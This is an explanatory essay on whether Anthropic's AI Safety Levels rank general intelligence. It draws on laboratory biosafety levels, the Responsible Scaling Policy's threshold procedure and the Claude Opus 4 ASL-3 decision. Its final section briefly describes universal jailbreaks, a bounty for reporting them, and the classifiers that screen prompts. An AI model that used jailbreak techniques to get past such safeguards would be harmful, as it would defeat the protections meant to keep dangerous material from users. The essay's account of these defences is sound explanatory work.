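# Reading AI Safety Levels as a Scale of General Intelligence

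## AI Safety Levels, general intelligence and the confusion between them

AI Safety Levels (ASLs) are numbered sets of safeguards that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, applies against the most severe risks from its AI systems. They are part of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary policy on catastrophic risk first published in September 2023 and revised many times since. The numbering is loosely based on laboratory biosafety levels. Anthropic's 2023 announcement briefly described the first three levels. ASL-1 was for systems that pose no meaningful catastrophic risk, such as a program that only plays chess. ASL-2 was for systems that show early signs of dangerous abilities, such as giving instructions for a biological weapon that aren't useful because they are too unreliable or too easy to find elsewhere. ASL-3 was for systems that substantially raise the risk of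 catastrophic misuse or show a low level of autonomy. ASL-4 and above were not yet defined.

People can read an AI Safety Level (ASL) number as a measure of general intelligence, where a higher number means a higher level (the intelligence reading), or as a label for the protections in force or required (the safeguard reading).

The safeguard reading follows the company's current wording. Anthropic explains in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that "ASL" has referred to groups of technical and operational safeguards since October 2024, and that before then it referred to models as well. "ASL-3 protections" is thus shorthand for a set of measures: filters that block dangerous requests, access controls for trusted users who are exempt from the filters, staged attacks on the company's own defences, rewards for outsiders who find weaknesses in them, and security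 controls. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis by the research organisation GovAI, likewise treats "AI Safety Levels" as the policy's name for the mitigations it required.

People who read AI Safety Levels as a scale of intelligence typically say things like "ASL-4 means near-AGI", where AGI is artificial general intelligence. This combines two claims. The first is that models at ASL-4 are more intelligent than models at ASL-3. The second is that ASL-4 corresponds to a fixed point on the scale, near human intelligence. The first claim could be true and the second false if every ASL-4 model were more intelligent than every ASL-3 model, but all of them were far short of AGI or well past it.

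### AGI, transformative AI and general ability

AGI, roughly, is AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work. Beyond that rough core, researchers disagree about which people, which work and how good a match. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, a paper from Google DeepMind better known as "Levels of AGI", went through nine definitions. At the permissive end, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the chatbots of that year already qualified, because they could take on such a wide range of topics and tasks. Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel, who popularised the term, meant a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can do. OpenAI's charter asks for "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Stricter still is a definition in the table that opens *Stop treating \`AGI' as the north-star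 goal of AI research*

In a 2025 paper against making AGI a research goal, AGI begins when an AI can outdo the smartest humans at every cognitive skill.

Transformative AI (TAI) is defined by its effects, as AI able to change the economy or science on a very large scale. Some authors define it more narrowly, as AI that could replace people in remote jobs. The definitions of TAI are no more settled than those of AGI, and a system could be one without being the other. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, note that generality alone does not transform a society, because a technology must also keep improving, spread through the economy and lead to complementary inventions. Generality may not be necessary either, since a system that does only one thing, but does it extremely well, could transform a science.

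General ability is a simpler notion than AGI or TAI. It is how well a system does across many unrelated kinds of task, and broad benchmark indices are meant to measure it. It comes in degrees, whereas AGI and TAI are thresholds that a system has or has not crossed. The intelligence reading treats ASL numbers as steps on a scale, so it needs a quantity that comes in degrees.

### A scale that does grade general intelligence

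"Levels of AGI" is an example of such a ladder, and OpenAI's five stages towards AGI are another attempt at one. Morris and colleagues grade systems on two dimensions, performance and generality. Performance, or depth, is how a system compares with people at a given task. Generality, or breadth, is the range of tasks on which the system reaches a given standard. The comparison is with adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's English prose is compared with that of fluent writers of English, not the whole population. The examples below are the paper's own approximate ratings from 2023.

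| Level | Standard | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | none | calculator software | people doing online piecework on Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1, Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2, Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | none yet |
| 3, Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | none yet |
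| 4, Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) | none yet |
| 5, Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold (protein shapes), Stockfish (chess) | none yet |

A general system reaches a level if it meets that level's standard on most of a wide range of cognitive tasks. The standard is the 50th, 90th or 99th percentile of skilled adults, depending on the level, and level 5 requires outperforming everyone. Excelling at only a few tasks does not raise the rating. In September 2023, the leading chatbots were Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most tasks, including mathematics, so their overall rating was Emerging AGI. The mathematics rating is long out of date. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company's models took 30 hours to formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem,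 which means writing it in a form that a computer can check.

The levels also show how much definitions of AGI differ. Morris and colleagues place Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition at level 1, Legg's at level 2 and OpenAI's at level 4. Someone who hears that ASL-4 means "near-AGI" therefore can't tell whether the speaker is thinking of a 2023 chatbot or a system that outperforms 99% of skilled adults at most tasks.

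The scale is unfinished as a measuring instrument because it has no benchmark, no settled set of tasks and no fixed value for *q*, which is expected to be very high but probably below 100%. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that the scale recognises only two degrees of breadth, narrow and general, and propose five. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that there is no set procedure for changing the levels or the choice of benchmarks, which leaves revision to the discretion of the laboratory that wrote them.

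In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Morris and Legg, state that no clear framework for measuring progress toward AGI exists. They propose testing systems on ten mental faculties, from perception and memory to social cognition, and comparing each score with those of a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. The result is a profile of ten scores, each with its own uncertainty. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) instead combines ten domains into one percentage, 27% for GPT-4 and 57% for GPT-5, while acknowledging that the underlying profiles are jagged. An ASL is also a single number, so reading it as a measure of general intelligence assumes that one number can adequately represent a jagged profile, which is open to question.

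### Four tests for a scale of general intelligence

Morris and colleagues' scale suggests four conditions for calling a number a measure of general intelligence, though they do not set these out themselves. The conditions do not depend on how anyone settles the details above.

1. The number belongs to the model itself.
2. The number sums up many kinds of task.
3. The number changes only if the model changes.
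4. The number never ranks a more able model below a less able one.

The number is tied to the model because of a principle that Morris and colleagues call "Potential, not Deployment". A system that can do the tasks gets the rating, even if law, ethics or caution keeps it off the market. For example, a scale of general intelligence has to give Claude Fable and Claude Mythos the same number because, according to Anthropic, they are the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards that let the company offer it to everyone, while Mythos goes to organisations that apply for access.

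Burnell and colleagues argue that evaluators should test whole systems, including built-in tools, because the bare model is becoming hard to isolate and testing it reveals little about how the product will perform. They admit that this has an awkward result. The intelligence credited to a model then depends on the software around it, as if a person became cleverer by picking up a calculator. Taken literally, whole-system testing might even lower Fable's score for biology questions that its filters block. A sensible test would include tools that extend what a system can do, but exclude restrictions on who may use it and for what.

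General intelligence differs from skill in its breadth. Chess programs beat every human player, but they would still sit at the bottom of a scale of general intelligence because they are narrow systems. Anthropic's 2023 announcement put a program that only plays chess at ASL-1, so this placement does not refute the reading of ASLs as a scale of general intelligence. The reading would fail this test if a model's ASL depended on one or two kinds of task and its other abilities made no difference.

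The requirement that the number change only when the model does needs a qualification, because an estimate of a model's abilities can change while the model stays the same. Better prompting may reveal skill that earlier testers missed. The comparison group may also change. Morris and colleagues leave open whether the humans in a test should have AI tools of their own, and a model's percentile will be lower against humans who have them. The number still measures ability after such revisions. The requirement rules out a number that changes because the developer rewrote its policy, improved its security or grew more cautious, while the model and estimates of its abilities stayed the same.

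The scale in "Levels of AGI" rules out inversions. If model A does at least as well as model B on every task, then A meets every standard that B meets, so its level cannot be lower. The two models can still share a level when A is better, because the scale is coarse.

Models with mixed strengths are harder to rank. Suppose two hypothetical systems are tested on ten tasks, and a system must meet a level's threshold on 80% of them to earn that level. The first system reaches the 95th percentile on seven tasks and the 40th on the other three. The second reaches the 55th percentile on all ten. The second is Competent by the rule in "Levels of AGI", but the first is not, because it clears the 50th percentile on only 70% of the tasks. A plain average puts the first well ahead, at 78.5 against 55. Both are defensible scales of general ability, yet they rank the two systems in opposite order. An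 inversion therefore counts against a scale only when one model is better on nearly every task or leads by a wide margin on a broad index.

### A measure and a piece of evidence

An ASL number that failed some of these tests might still give an outsider weak evidence of how able a model is. That is a different claim from saying that the number measures intelligence, but people who argue about the levels easily confuse the two.

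AI Safety Levels can be compared to hospital monitors. A patient wired to several monitors is more likely to be gravely ill than a patient with none. But doctors also attach monitors when they cannot yet rule out a heart attack, and some hospitals are more cautious than others, so counting monitors is not a reliable way to rank patients by how ill they are.

An ASL number would measure general ability only if ability determined it, apart from errors in testing, but it can be evidence of ability just by being more common among more able models. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80% of the more able half of models carry a certain ASL number and 40% of the less able half do. An observer who gave a model even odds of belonging to the more able half should move to odds of two to one, or about 67%, on learning that it carries the number. That is useful information, but it is far from a measurement.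 Someone who already has the model's scores on a broad set of benchmarks might learn nothing further about its general ability from the ASL number.

There are reasons to take the evidence claim seriously. Anthropic has considered particular dangerous abilities when deciding what protections a model needs, and those abilities may well grow as the model's other abilities do. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic says the model had no specific training for cyber tasks and attributes any skill it has at them to general capability gains. Morris and colleagues likewise call capabilities prerequisites for AI risks.

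Morris and colleagues also give reasons to expect the link to be loose. Risk depends on the interface, the task, the setting and the user as well as on the model, and systems can acquire skills in different orders. One might master chemical engineering before it reasons well about ethics, which they consider a potentially dangerous combination. Such a model could need strict protections that a more rounded one would not. They also discuss the first RSP, whose levels they take to define the risk associated with a system. They suggest adding test items matched to the ASLs to any future AGI benchmark, to connect points on their scale to specific risks and safeguards. This proposal treats the ASLs and the levels of AGI as separate scales, and testing would show how closely they correspond.

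## What laboratory biosafety levels measure

A biosafety level (BSL) is one of four numbered sets of laboratory practices, equipment and building features for work with viruses, bacteria and other biological agents. Anthropic (2023) loosely modeled its AI Safety Levels on the US government's version.

The idea of four levels predates the manual that made them standard. In 1980, a committee of specialists in arboviruses, the viruses that mosquitoes, ticks and similar animals carry, published four increasingly strict sets of laboratory practices. According to *Agent Summary Statements*, the section of the current US manual on individual agents, the committee first surveyed laboratories about each virus. It asked how often workers had caught the virus and what precautions they were using, how much work laboratories did with it, and whether staff were immune. It also considered how severe natural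 infections were in adults and whether the virus caused disease in animals abroad.

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) published the first edition of their general biosafety manual in 1984. The current edition is CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, from 2020. It contains recommended practices, and its editors stress in the foreword that they did not write it as a regulation, though some people use it as one.

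### The four levels

Each biosafety level adds requirements to those of the level below. Many of the additions guard against aerosols, which are droplets or particles small enough to float in the air and reach the lungs. The main equipment for this is the biological safety cabinet, an enclosed, ventilated workspace that filters the air leaving it.

| Level | Typical work | Practices | Equipment | Building |
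|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | well-understood agents that do not consistently cause disease in healthy adults | hand washing, no food or drink, careful handling of sharp objects, decontamination of waste | lab coats, with gloves and eye protection as needed | a door, a sink, benches that are easy to clean |
| BSL-2 adds | agents of moderate hazard, such as dengue virus | training in the particular agents, expert supervision, restricted access during work | safety cabinets or similar containment for any step that may cause splashes or aerosols | self-closing doors, an eyewash station, a means of decontaminating waste |
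| BSL-3 adds | agents that can cause serious or fatal disease when inhaled, such as the tuberculosis bacterium | tighter control of entry, decontamination of lab clothing before laundering | safety cabinets or similar containment for all open work with infectious material | two sets of self-closing doors, air that flows inward, no recirculation of exhaust air |
| BSL-4 adds | exotic agents that often kill and have no vaccine or treatment, such as Marburg virus | a change of clothes on entry, a shower on exit, decontamination of everything that leaves | sealed cabinets with built-in gloves, or full-body suits with their own air supply | a separate building or isolated zone with its own air and waste systems |

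Everything in the last three columns describes people, equipment or rooms. CDC's *Laboratory Biosafety Level Criteria*, a chapter from an earlier edition of the manual, states that the levels ascend "by degree of protection provided" to staff, the environment and the community.

### How a laboratory chooses a level

The manual's core principle is "protocol-driven risk assessment", where a protocol is a planned piece of work, so looking up the organism in a list is only the first step. ASPR's *Biosafety Levels*, an explainer from the US health department's preparedness office, also describes risk assessments made for each experiment.

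The sixth edition divides the assessment into six steps. The laboratory first considers the agent: how severe the disease is, how few particles it takes to infect someone, how it spreads, and whether laboratory workers have caught it before. It then considers the procedure. Spinning a sample in a centrifuge can create an aerosol, for example, and a large or concentrated culture is more dangerous than a swab. The laboratory uses both assessments to choose a provisional level and any extra precautions, then reviews these choices with a biosafety professional or committee. Stony Brook University's *Biosafety Risk Assessment / Risk Groups* gives the last two steps as checking that staff have the skills to work safely and revisiting the plan regularly.

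Risk assessments also consider available vaccines and treatments. *General Principles of Biological Safety Risk Assessment*, a guide to the previous edition, lists them immediately after the agent's ability to cause disease. A vaccine makes an accident less likely to infect anyone, and a treatment makes an infection less likely to kill, so either can justify a lower level of containment.

Biosafety specialists have a separate scale for the organisms themselves, which sorts biological agents into risk groups by the harm they do and the treatments available. In the NIH's version, Risk Group 1 agents do not cause disease in healthy adults. Risk Group 2 agents cause disease that is rarely serious and that doctors can often prevent or treat. Risk Group 3 agents cause serious or lethal disease that doctors may be able to prevent or treat. Risk Group 4 agents cause serious or lethal disease that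 doctors usually cannot prevent or treat.

*Biological Risk Assessment*, a chapter of the manual's fifth edition, says that the four risk groups correlate with the four biosafety levels but are not equivalent to them. A biosafety level also depends on the work planned with an agent, which its risk group does not take into account. Risk groups can also vary by country, because national authorities weigh such things as the treatments available and whether the disease already occurs there. Bickell, in *Behind the Biohazard Sign*, gives the example of the anthrax bacterium, which some countries put in Risk Group 2 and others in Risk Group 3.

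### One virus, several levels

The recommended biosafety level for HIV depends on the procedure. The NIH puts the virus in Risk Group 3, but the manual recommends only BSL-2 for blood, body fluids and tissues from infected people. It recommends BSL-3 practices, but allows a BSL-2 facility, for growing the virus in ordinary research quantities, handling concentrated preparations or doing anything that may release droplets. It recommends a full BSL-3 laboratory for working with large volumes or preparing concentrated virus.

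All three cases involve the same virus, but they differ in how much of it there is and how easily it could reach a worker. The middle arrangement also shows that a level's requirements can be separated, because a laboratory can follow the working rules of one level in a building designed for another.

Vaccinating laboratory staff can lower the biosafety level required for work with a virus, even though the virus itself is unchanged. The tick-borne encephalitis viruses of central Europe (Absettarov, Hanzalova, Hypr and Kumlinge) are almost identical and can cause inflammation of the brain. The manual's alphabetical table puts all four at BSL-4, but the accompanying text lowers this to BSL-3 if every worker at risk has had the vaccine. Their close relative, Russian spring-summer encephalitis virus, stays at BSL-4 because researchers have not established that the vaccine works against it.

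Junin virus, which causes a haemorrhagic fever in Argentina, spans an even wider range of levels. The table lists the wild virus at BSL-4. BSL-3 is enough for the same virus if staff are immune and the laboratory filters its exhaust air. The weakened strain used as a vaccine needs only BSL-2 because the organism itself is different.

Levels can also change with experience. The 1980 committee counted 15 laboratory infections with West Nile virus, but the past two decades have produced only three published cases, all from accidents with sharp objects. The virus has meanwhile spread to nearly all of the United States. For these reasons the sixth edition recommends BSL-2 for work that laboratories had been doing at BSL-3. The virus was no milder, but laboratories had better equipment, and an escape would presumably add little to what mosquitoes were already spreading.

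A high biosafety level may mean that an agent is known to be very dangerous, or that nobody yet knows enough about it to treat it as safe. The manual's tables give a coded reason for each virus's level, and one of the codes stands for "insufficient experience" with the virus in laboratories with low containment. Another marks viruses placed at BSL-4 because they closely resemble a known BSL-4 agent and too few people have worked with them.

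A biosafety level is a judgement about how much protection a particular piece of work needs. It can change with the size of the culture, whether the staff are vaccinated and the condition of the laboratory equipment, even when the organism stays the same, so it does not measure the organism or even its danger.

Biosafety levels also don't rank organisms by complexity. The standard laboratory strain of the bacterium *E. coli* has more than 4,000 genes and belongs at BSL-1. The most dangerous malaria parasite has more than 5,000 genes and a life cycle split between mosquitoes and people, yet laboratories generally handle it at BSL-2. Ebola virus has seven genes, cannot reproduce outside a host's cells and belongs at BSL-4. The NIH's Risk Group 4 contains only viruses. Simpler organisms don't always get higher levels either, since dengue is also a virus with a tiny genome and needs only BSL-2.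 Complexity has very little to do with an organism's biosafety level, so it would be a mistake to call Ebola more "advanced" than a malaria parasite because its level is higher.

The comparison with laboratories shows only that a numbered list of safeguards need not also rank the things it guards against. It doesn't prove that reading ASLs as a scale of intelligence is the same mistake, because a microbe can be deadly without being complex, while the harm an AI system could do may depend a good deal on how capable it is.

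### Why the World Health Organization dropped fixed levels

Even specialists use a level as a label for an organism. *Summary of Changes to the World Health Organization Laboratory Biosafety Manual*, from ABSA International, the professional association for biosafety, refers to "biosafety level 4 agents". This shorthand is usually harmless, since most work with Ebola virus does take place at BSL-4, but it makes it easy to forget that the level describes the laboratory.

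The World Health Organization (WHO) came to see this as a problem. Its manual, first published in 1983, used to sort agents into risk groups and laboratories into biosafety levels. *Laboratory biosafety manual, fourth edition* (2020) dropped that scheme and gave confusion between the two scales as one reason. WHO says in the foreword that the old classification may be a logical starting point, but that it led to the "misconception" that an agent's risk group directly corresponds to a laboratory's biosafety level. WHO says the actual risk also depends on the procedure and on the competence of the people carrying it out. Its announcement of the new edition (WHO, 2021) again contrasted this approach with the "conventional equation of pathogen risk group and biosafety level".

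Another reason was that WHO wanted countries with little money to be able to run safe laboratories, which is harder if a pathogen's name automatically calls for an expensive building. Technology had also changed. Many laboratories now diagnose infections with molecular tests such as PCR, which detects genetic material, so they no longer need to grow the live agent, a much riskier procedure. WHO also cites a review which found that human factors caused most of the recent laboratory infections, with failures of engineering controls contributing less. A better building does little to protect a worker who is untrained or skips the protective equipment.

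The fourth edition replaces the four levels with core requirements for all laboratories, heightened control measures for work that the core requirements cannot make safe enough, and maximum containment measures for work with very high risks. A laboratory estimates how likely an accident is and how bad the consequences would be, then chooses measures to bring the risk down to an acceptable level. WHO gives the example of a vial of blood that contains Ebola virus. The vial poses no risk to laboratory staff until they come into contact with the blood, so the risk depends on more than the virus's properties.

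During the COVID-19 pandemic, people carried out rapid tests outside laboratories, while laboratories that isolated the live virus used heightened control measures. A single biosafety level for the virus would have been too strict for rapid testing or too lax for isolating the live virus.

WHO dropped the numbered levels and the fixed package of measures that came with each one. Its three sets of measures still run from less to more protection, and the maximum containment measures describe laboratories that others would call BSL-4. The US manual has kept its four levels and relies on risk assessment to prevent people from applying them mechanically. Anthropic has also since moved away from fixed levels.

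### How AI Safety Levels differed from the start

Anthropic's 2023 policy used the laboratory system as a precedent for its terminology. According to a footnote, an ASL number was primarily the name of a set of safety measures, as a BSL number is. The policy also allowed for something like the vaccination rule. A model that first needed ASL-3 measures for national security reasons might later need only ASL-2 measures if defences against biological or cyber attacks improved.

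Laboratories classify agents by risk group and safeguards by biosafety level, so one can say that a Risk Group 3 virus is in a BSL-2 laboratory. WHO's readers arrived at their misconception by merging these two scales. Anthropic did not borrow the separation and used one number for both. Each defined row of its 2023 table listed a model's dangerous capabilities and the measures for containing and deploying it under a single ASL. In the same footnote, Anthropic accepted "ASL-3 model" as a convenient colloquial name for a model whose abilities called for ASL-3 measures.

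Anthropic pointed out a different problem with the comparison. The highest biosafety levels cover specific pathogens that exist today, so biosafety experts can study Ebola virus and past accidents with it before requiring protective suits and showers. In 2023, the ASLs above those of existing models were for systems that nobody had built. Anthropic compared defining these levels to "building the airplane while flying it". It promised to define ASL-4 before training any ASL-3 model, ASL-5 before training any ASL-4 model, and so on, rather than define every level in advance.

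Biosafety levels stop at 4, and every level applies to existing laboratories and organisms, whereas the last row of Anthropic's table was labeled "ASL-5+", followed by an ellipsis.

Biosafety levels stop at BSL-4, while AI Safety Levels have no fixed top, and this affects how people read them. Someone who wants to know what BSL-4 means can look at the air-supplied suits and isolated buildings. Microbes also don't move up the biosafety levels over the years, whereas AI developers expected each generation of models to be more capable than the last. Anthropic wrote of defining ASL-4 by the time "we reach ASL-3", as if developers would arrive at each level in turn. The upper levels had no safeguards yet for a reader to picture. The table showed only that ASL-5 came after ASL-4, so the obvious guess was that the levels tracked the models' intelligence.

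## How a model is assigned an AI Safety Level

Anthropic decides which AI Safety Level a model needs by testing it for a short list of dangerous abilities and then looking up the protections required for those abilities. This procedure comes from version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect in May 2025, the same month the company first released a model under ASL-3. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, and in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) the ASL numbers are now only names for the protections on existing models.

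### From testing to sign-off

A capability threshold describes a dangerous ability that calls for stronger safeguards once a model has it. Version 2.2 set thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and for AI research. A model reaches CBRN-3 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it. It reaches CBRN-4 if it can substantially help the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state. The AI research thresholds describe models that could do the work of a junior Anthropic researcher or greatly speed up AI progress. Anthropic also monitored models' skill at cyberattacks, but had not decided what level should count as a threshold.

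Staff first checked whether a new model was "notably more capable" than the last one to go through full testing. It was if its scores in the relevant fields had risen as much as they normally would with four times the training computation, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and prompting had accumulated. A model that met neither condition needed no further tests unless the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, ordered them. This check was the closest the procedure came to measuring general ability, because Anthropic planned to base it on a mix of material such as coding and science. But it only determined whether full testing went ahead, not which level the model was assigned.

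In full testing, staff identified the most likely and most damaging ways to misuse the model and tested it for the skills involved. They also estimated how much its scores would improve before the next round. They had to make a serious effort to bring out the model's best performance, and they used versions without safety training because an attacker might steal the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) or find a jailbreak (a prompt that gets past its refusals). The assessment therefore counted a model's ability to explain how to make a weapon, even if the model would normally refuse to do so.

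Staff then tried to rule out each threshold by making a convincing case that the model was far enough below it. If they couldn't, Anthropic would act as though the model had crossed the threshold. The company foresaw that there might be a long period when nobody had shown that models were close to a threshold, but nobody could show that they were far enough below it either.

The safeguards required at each threshold fell under a deployment standard, which covers measures against misuse, and a security standard, which covers measures against theft of the weights. CBRN-3 required both standards at ASL-3. Anthropic expected to require both at ASL-4 for CBRN-4, but had not yet worked out what they would contain. One of the AI research thresholds required ASL-3 security without ASL-3 deployment measures, so a model could need ASL-3 for security and only ASL-2 for deployment.

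Anthropic's chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision based on a written report, which they had to share before a release with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy. A model that needed ASL-3 also needed a second report showing that the safeguards met the standard, and more tests to check that it did not need ASL-4. If the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic could use temporary measures that gave the same assurance. If it couldn't do that, it would withdraw the model, or delete the weights if it could not protect them well enough.

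### The rule as a formula

Anthropic gives the rule in words, but it is short enough to write as a formula. Let *T* be the set of thresholds, *R(m)* the thresholds that Anthropic has ruled out for model *m*, and *s(t)* the ASL that threshold *t* demands. The level that the model needs is then

$$L(m) = \max\left(\{2\} \cup \{\, s(t) : t \in T,\ t \notin R(m) \,\}\right)$$

A model's level is the highest one required by any capability threshold that Anthropic has not ruled out. For example, a model needs ASL-3 if Anthropic rules out every threshold except CBRN-3, and ASL-4 if it cannot rule out CBRN-4 either. If Anthropic rules out all of them, the model stays at the default, ASL-2. Deployment and security have separate standards, so Anthropic determines the required level for each.

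The formula for a model's AI Safety Level takes a maximum over a few dangers. A courier handles a parcel in the same way, according to the most hazardous thing in it, so one loose lithium battery puts the whole parcel in a special class, whatever else is inside. An average over many abilities responds differently to gains. In an average over 100 tasks, a ten-point gain on any one task raises the result by a tenth of a point. In the formula, a gain on a harmless task has no effect. A gain on a dangerous task also has no effect until testers can no longer rule out that the model has reached a threshold, and then the level rises by a whole step.

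The formula also uses only a yes or no for each threshold, not a score. Each answer depends on the quality of the tests as well as the model's ability. Weak tests rule out fewer thresholds and so push the level up. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that confidently ruling out one of the AI research thresholds was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than the company would like.

### Three invented systems

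The three imaginary systems below, with invented scores out of 100, illustrate the difference between a maximum and an average. Suppose that testers can rule out CBRN-3 for any system that scores below 50 on planning a weapon.

| Task | Chess engine | Virology assistant | Office assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 100 | 5 | 40 |
| Writing | 0 | 30 | 85 |
| Coding | 0 | 20 | 80 |
| Spreadsheets | 0 | 15 | 90 |
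| Mathematics | 0 | 20 | 75 |
| Weapons planning | 0 | 75 | 20 |
| **Average** | 16.7 | 27.5 | 65 |
| **ASL** | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The chess engine is at ASL-1, where Anthropic put chess-only systems in 2023. The strength of its play makes no difference. An engine that beats the world champion and one that loses to children are both at ASL-1. (The formula starts at 2 because ASL-2 was the default for all of Anthropic's own models by 2025.)

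The office assistant outperforms the virology assistant on five of the six tasks and has an average more than twice as high, yet it needs only ASL-2, while the virology assistant needs ASL-3. If the office assistant scored 100 on every task except weapons planning, its average would rise to 86.7 and it would still need only ASL-2. Raising its weapons planning score alone, from 20 to 50, would increase its average by just five points, to 70, but the assistant would then need ASL-3.

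A model's AI Safety Level depends on a few abilities in two fields, and its other abilities count only if they add to one of those. A scale of general intelligence would have to combine performance on many kinds of task.

The virology assistant may be impossible to build. CBRN-3 is about guiding a beginner through a long and difficult project, and a system that could explain, plan and troubleshoot well enough to do that would probably be decent at office work too. Narrow systems that matter for biological weapons do exist. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), a review for the research group Epoch AI, mentions biological design tools such as AlphaFold 3 and ESM3, which might do more than language models to make the worst attacks worse. But these tools are most useful to specialists, so they fit CBRN-3 poorly. The example shows that the rule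 allows a less generally capable model to receive a higher level, but not how often this happens among real models.

### The decision on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 together in May 2025. It put Opus 4 under ASL-3, the first time it had used that level, and put Sonnet 4 under ASL-2, like all its earlier models.

Anthropic made part of the decision before it had the results. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below CBRN-3 to stay at ASL-2, but it had improved on some weapons-related tasks. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that after that launch, the company decided to give its next most advanced model stronger protections even if it had not yet established that the model needed them. It wanted to have the protections ready before they became compulsory and to start improving them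 through use.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the two models describes mostly rule-out tests, on which a poor score shows that a model lacks an ability. It also describes a few rule-in tests, which are harder to run and are meant to show that a model has the ability. Staff tested several versions of each model saved during training, including some without safety training, and put all the scores in the report for the decision-makers. One team wrote the report on the model's abilities, another wrote a critique of it, and both documents went to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

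The central experiment was an uplift trial, which measures how much better people do at a task with a model's help. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A control group had only basic internet resources, and other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Experts from the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The control group scored 25% on average, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%. Every participant's plan contained critical failures.

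| Test | How Anthropic read the scores | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift trial (score relative to control group) | up to 2.8 times: acceptable risk; 5 times or more: significant added risk | 2.53 times | 1.70 times |
| Long virology task 1 | below 0.50: ruled out; above 0.80: ruled in | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| Long virology task 2 | same | 0.72 | 0.635 |
| Questions on biological weapons | concern at 27 of 33 answers better than experts' | 17 | 17 |

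Opus 4 did not clearly cross the CBRN-3 threshold. Its uplift trial result was within the range Anthropic had called acceptable, but close enough to the limit that the company felt unable to rule out CBRN-3. It passed the rule-in mark on one virology task and fell in the middle zone on the other. It did slightly worse than Sonnet 3.7 on the weapons questions, though Anthropic considered the human grading of that test unreliable. In another test, no model could design DNA fragments that would both assemble into a virus and get past DNA suppliers' screening. The Deloitte specialists, who questioned the models over three days, reported that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in some parts of the process but still made errors that would have stopped many attackers.

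Ho and Berg point out that the control group in the uplift trial scored 25%, so a fivefold improvement would mean a score of 125%, and that Anthropic did not explain whether scores could go above 100%. They add that the public cannot check the grading scheme or see where the cut-offs came from.

Sonnet 4 stayed at ASL-2 because Anthropic judged that it had not improved enough in the relevant fields. Its uplift of 1.70 times was close to Sonnet 3.7's 1.53 times, and the Deloitte specialists found it about as useful to an attacker as Sonnet 3.7 and clearly less useful than Opus 4. The evidence was not conclusive, because Sonnet 4 was in the middle zone on both virology tasks, where the scoring rules call for further evaluation, and the uplift trial had used an early version that was probably weaker than the finished model. Anthropic weighed the results together and did not expect more testing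 to change its conclusion. Sonnet 4 did not move up a level even though Anthropic described it as generally more capable than Sonnet 3.7.

Anthropic ruled out ASL-4 for both models. A biosecurity expert spent two days trying to get Opus 4 to help design new weapons, and concluded that it was unlikely to help specialists to a worrying degree. On the AI research thresholds, every Anthropic researcher who answered a survey agreed that Opus 4 could not do the job of a junior colleague.

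Anthropic said in its public announcement that it had not yet determined whether Opus 4's abilities called for ASL-3, and it never announced a finding that they did. The system card lists ASL-3 as "required" for the model, which is consistent with the announcement because the policy requires ASL-3 for any model that the company cannot clear. In the *Time* article *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Perrigo quotes the company's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, as saying that Opus 4 was "close enough that we can't rule it out". Kaplan added that Anthropic could go back to ASL-2 if further tests showed that the model did not need the stricter measures.

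Ho and Berg, outside reviewers who compared the biological tests of eight AI companies, reached much the same view. They did not think the tests gave strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons. Most were written tests, which cannot measure laboratory skill or access to equipment. But they considered the move to ASL-3 largely justified because the results made the danger plausible. Their review does not establish whether Opus 4 was over the threshold. Anthropic assigned the model to ASL-3 because it could not settle that question and its policy was to err on the side of caution in such cases.

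### What ASL-3 added

The main new defence against misuse was a set of classifiers. These are separate language models that scan users' prompts and Claude's answers as they appear and block a narrow range of dangerous material, at first only material on biological weapons. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples of forbidden, borderline and clearly harmless conversations. Slower systems checked for anything the classifiers had missed. The company also paid outsiders to report universal jailbreaks, which get past a model's defences reliably. Perrigo reports that by the launch one such jailbreak had been found through the scheme, earning its finder $25,000. When a new jailbreak appeared, Anthropic could have a model write many variations on it and train the classifiers to recognise them.

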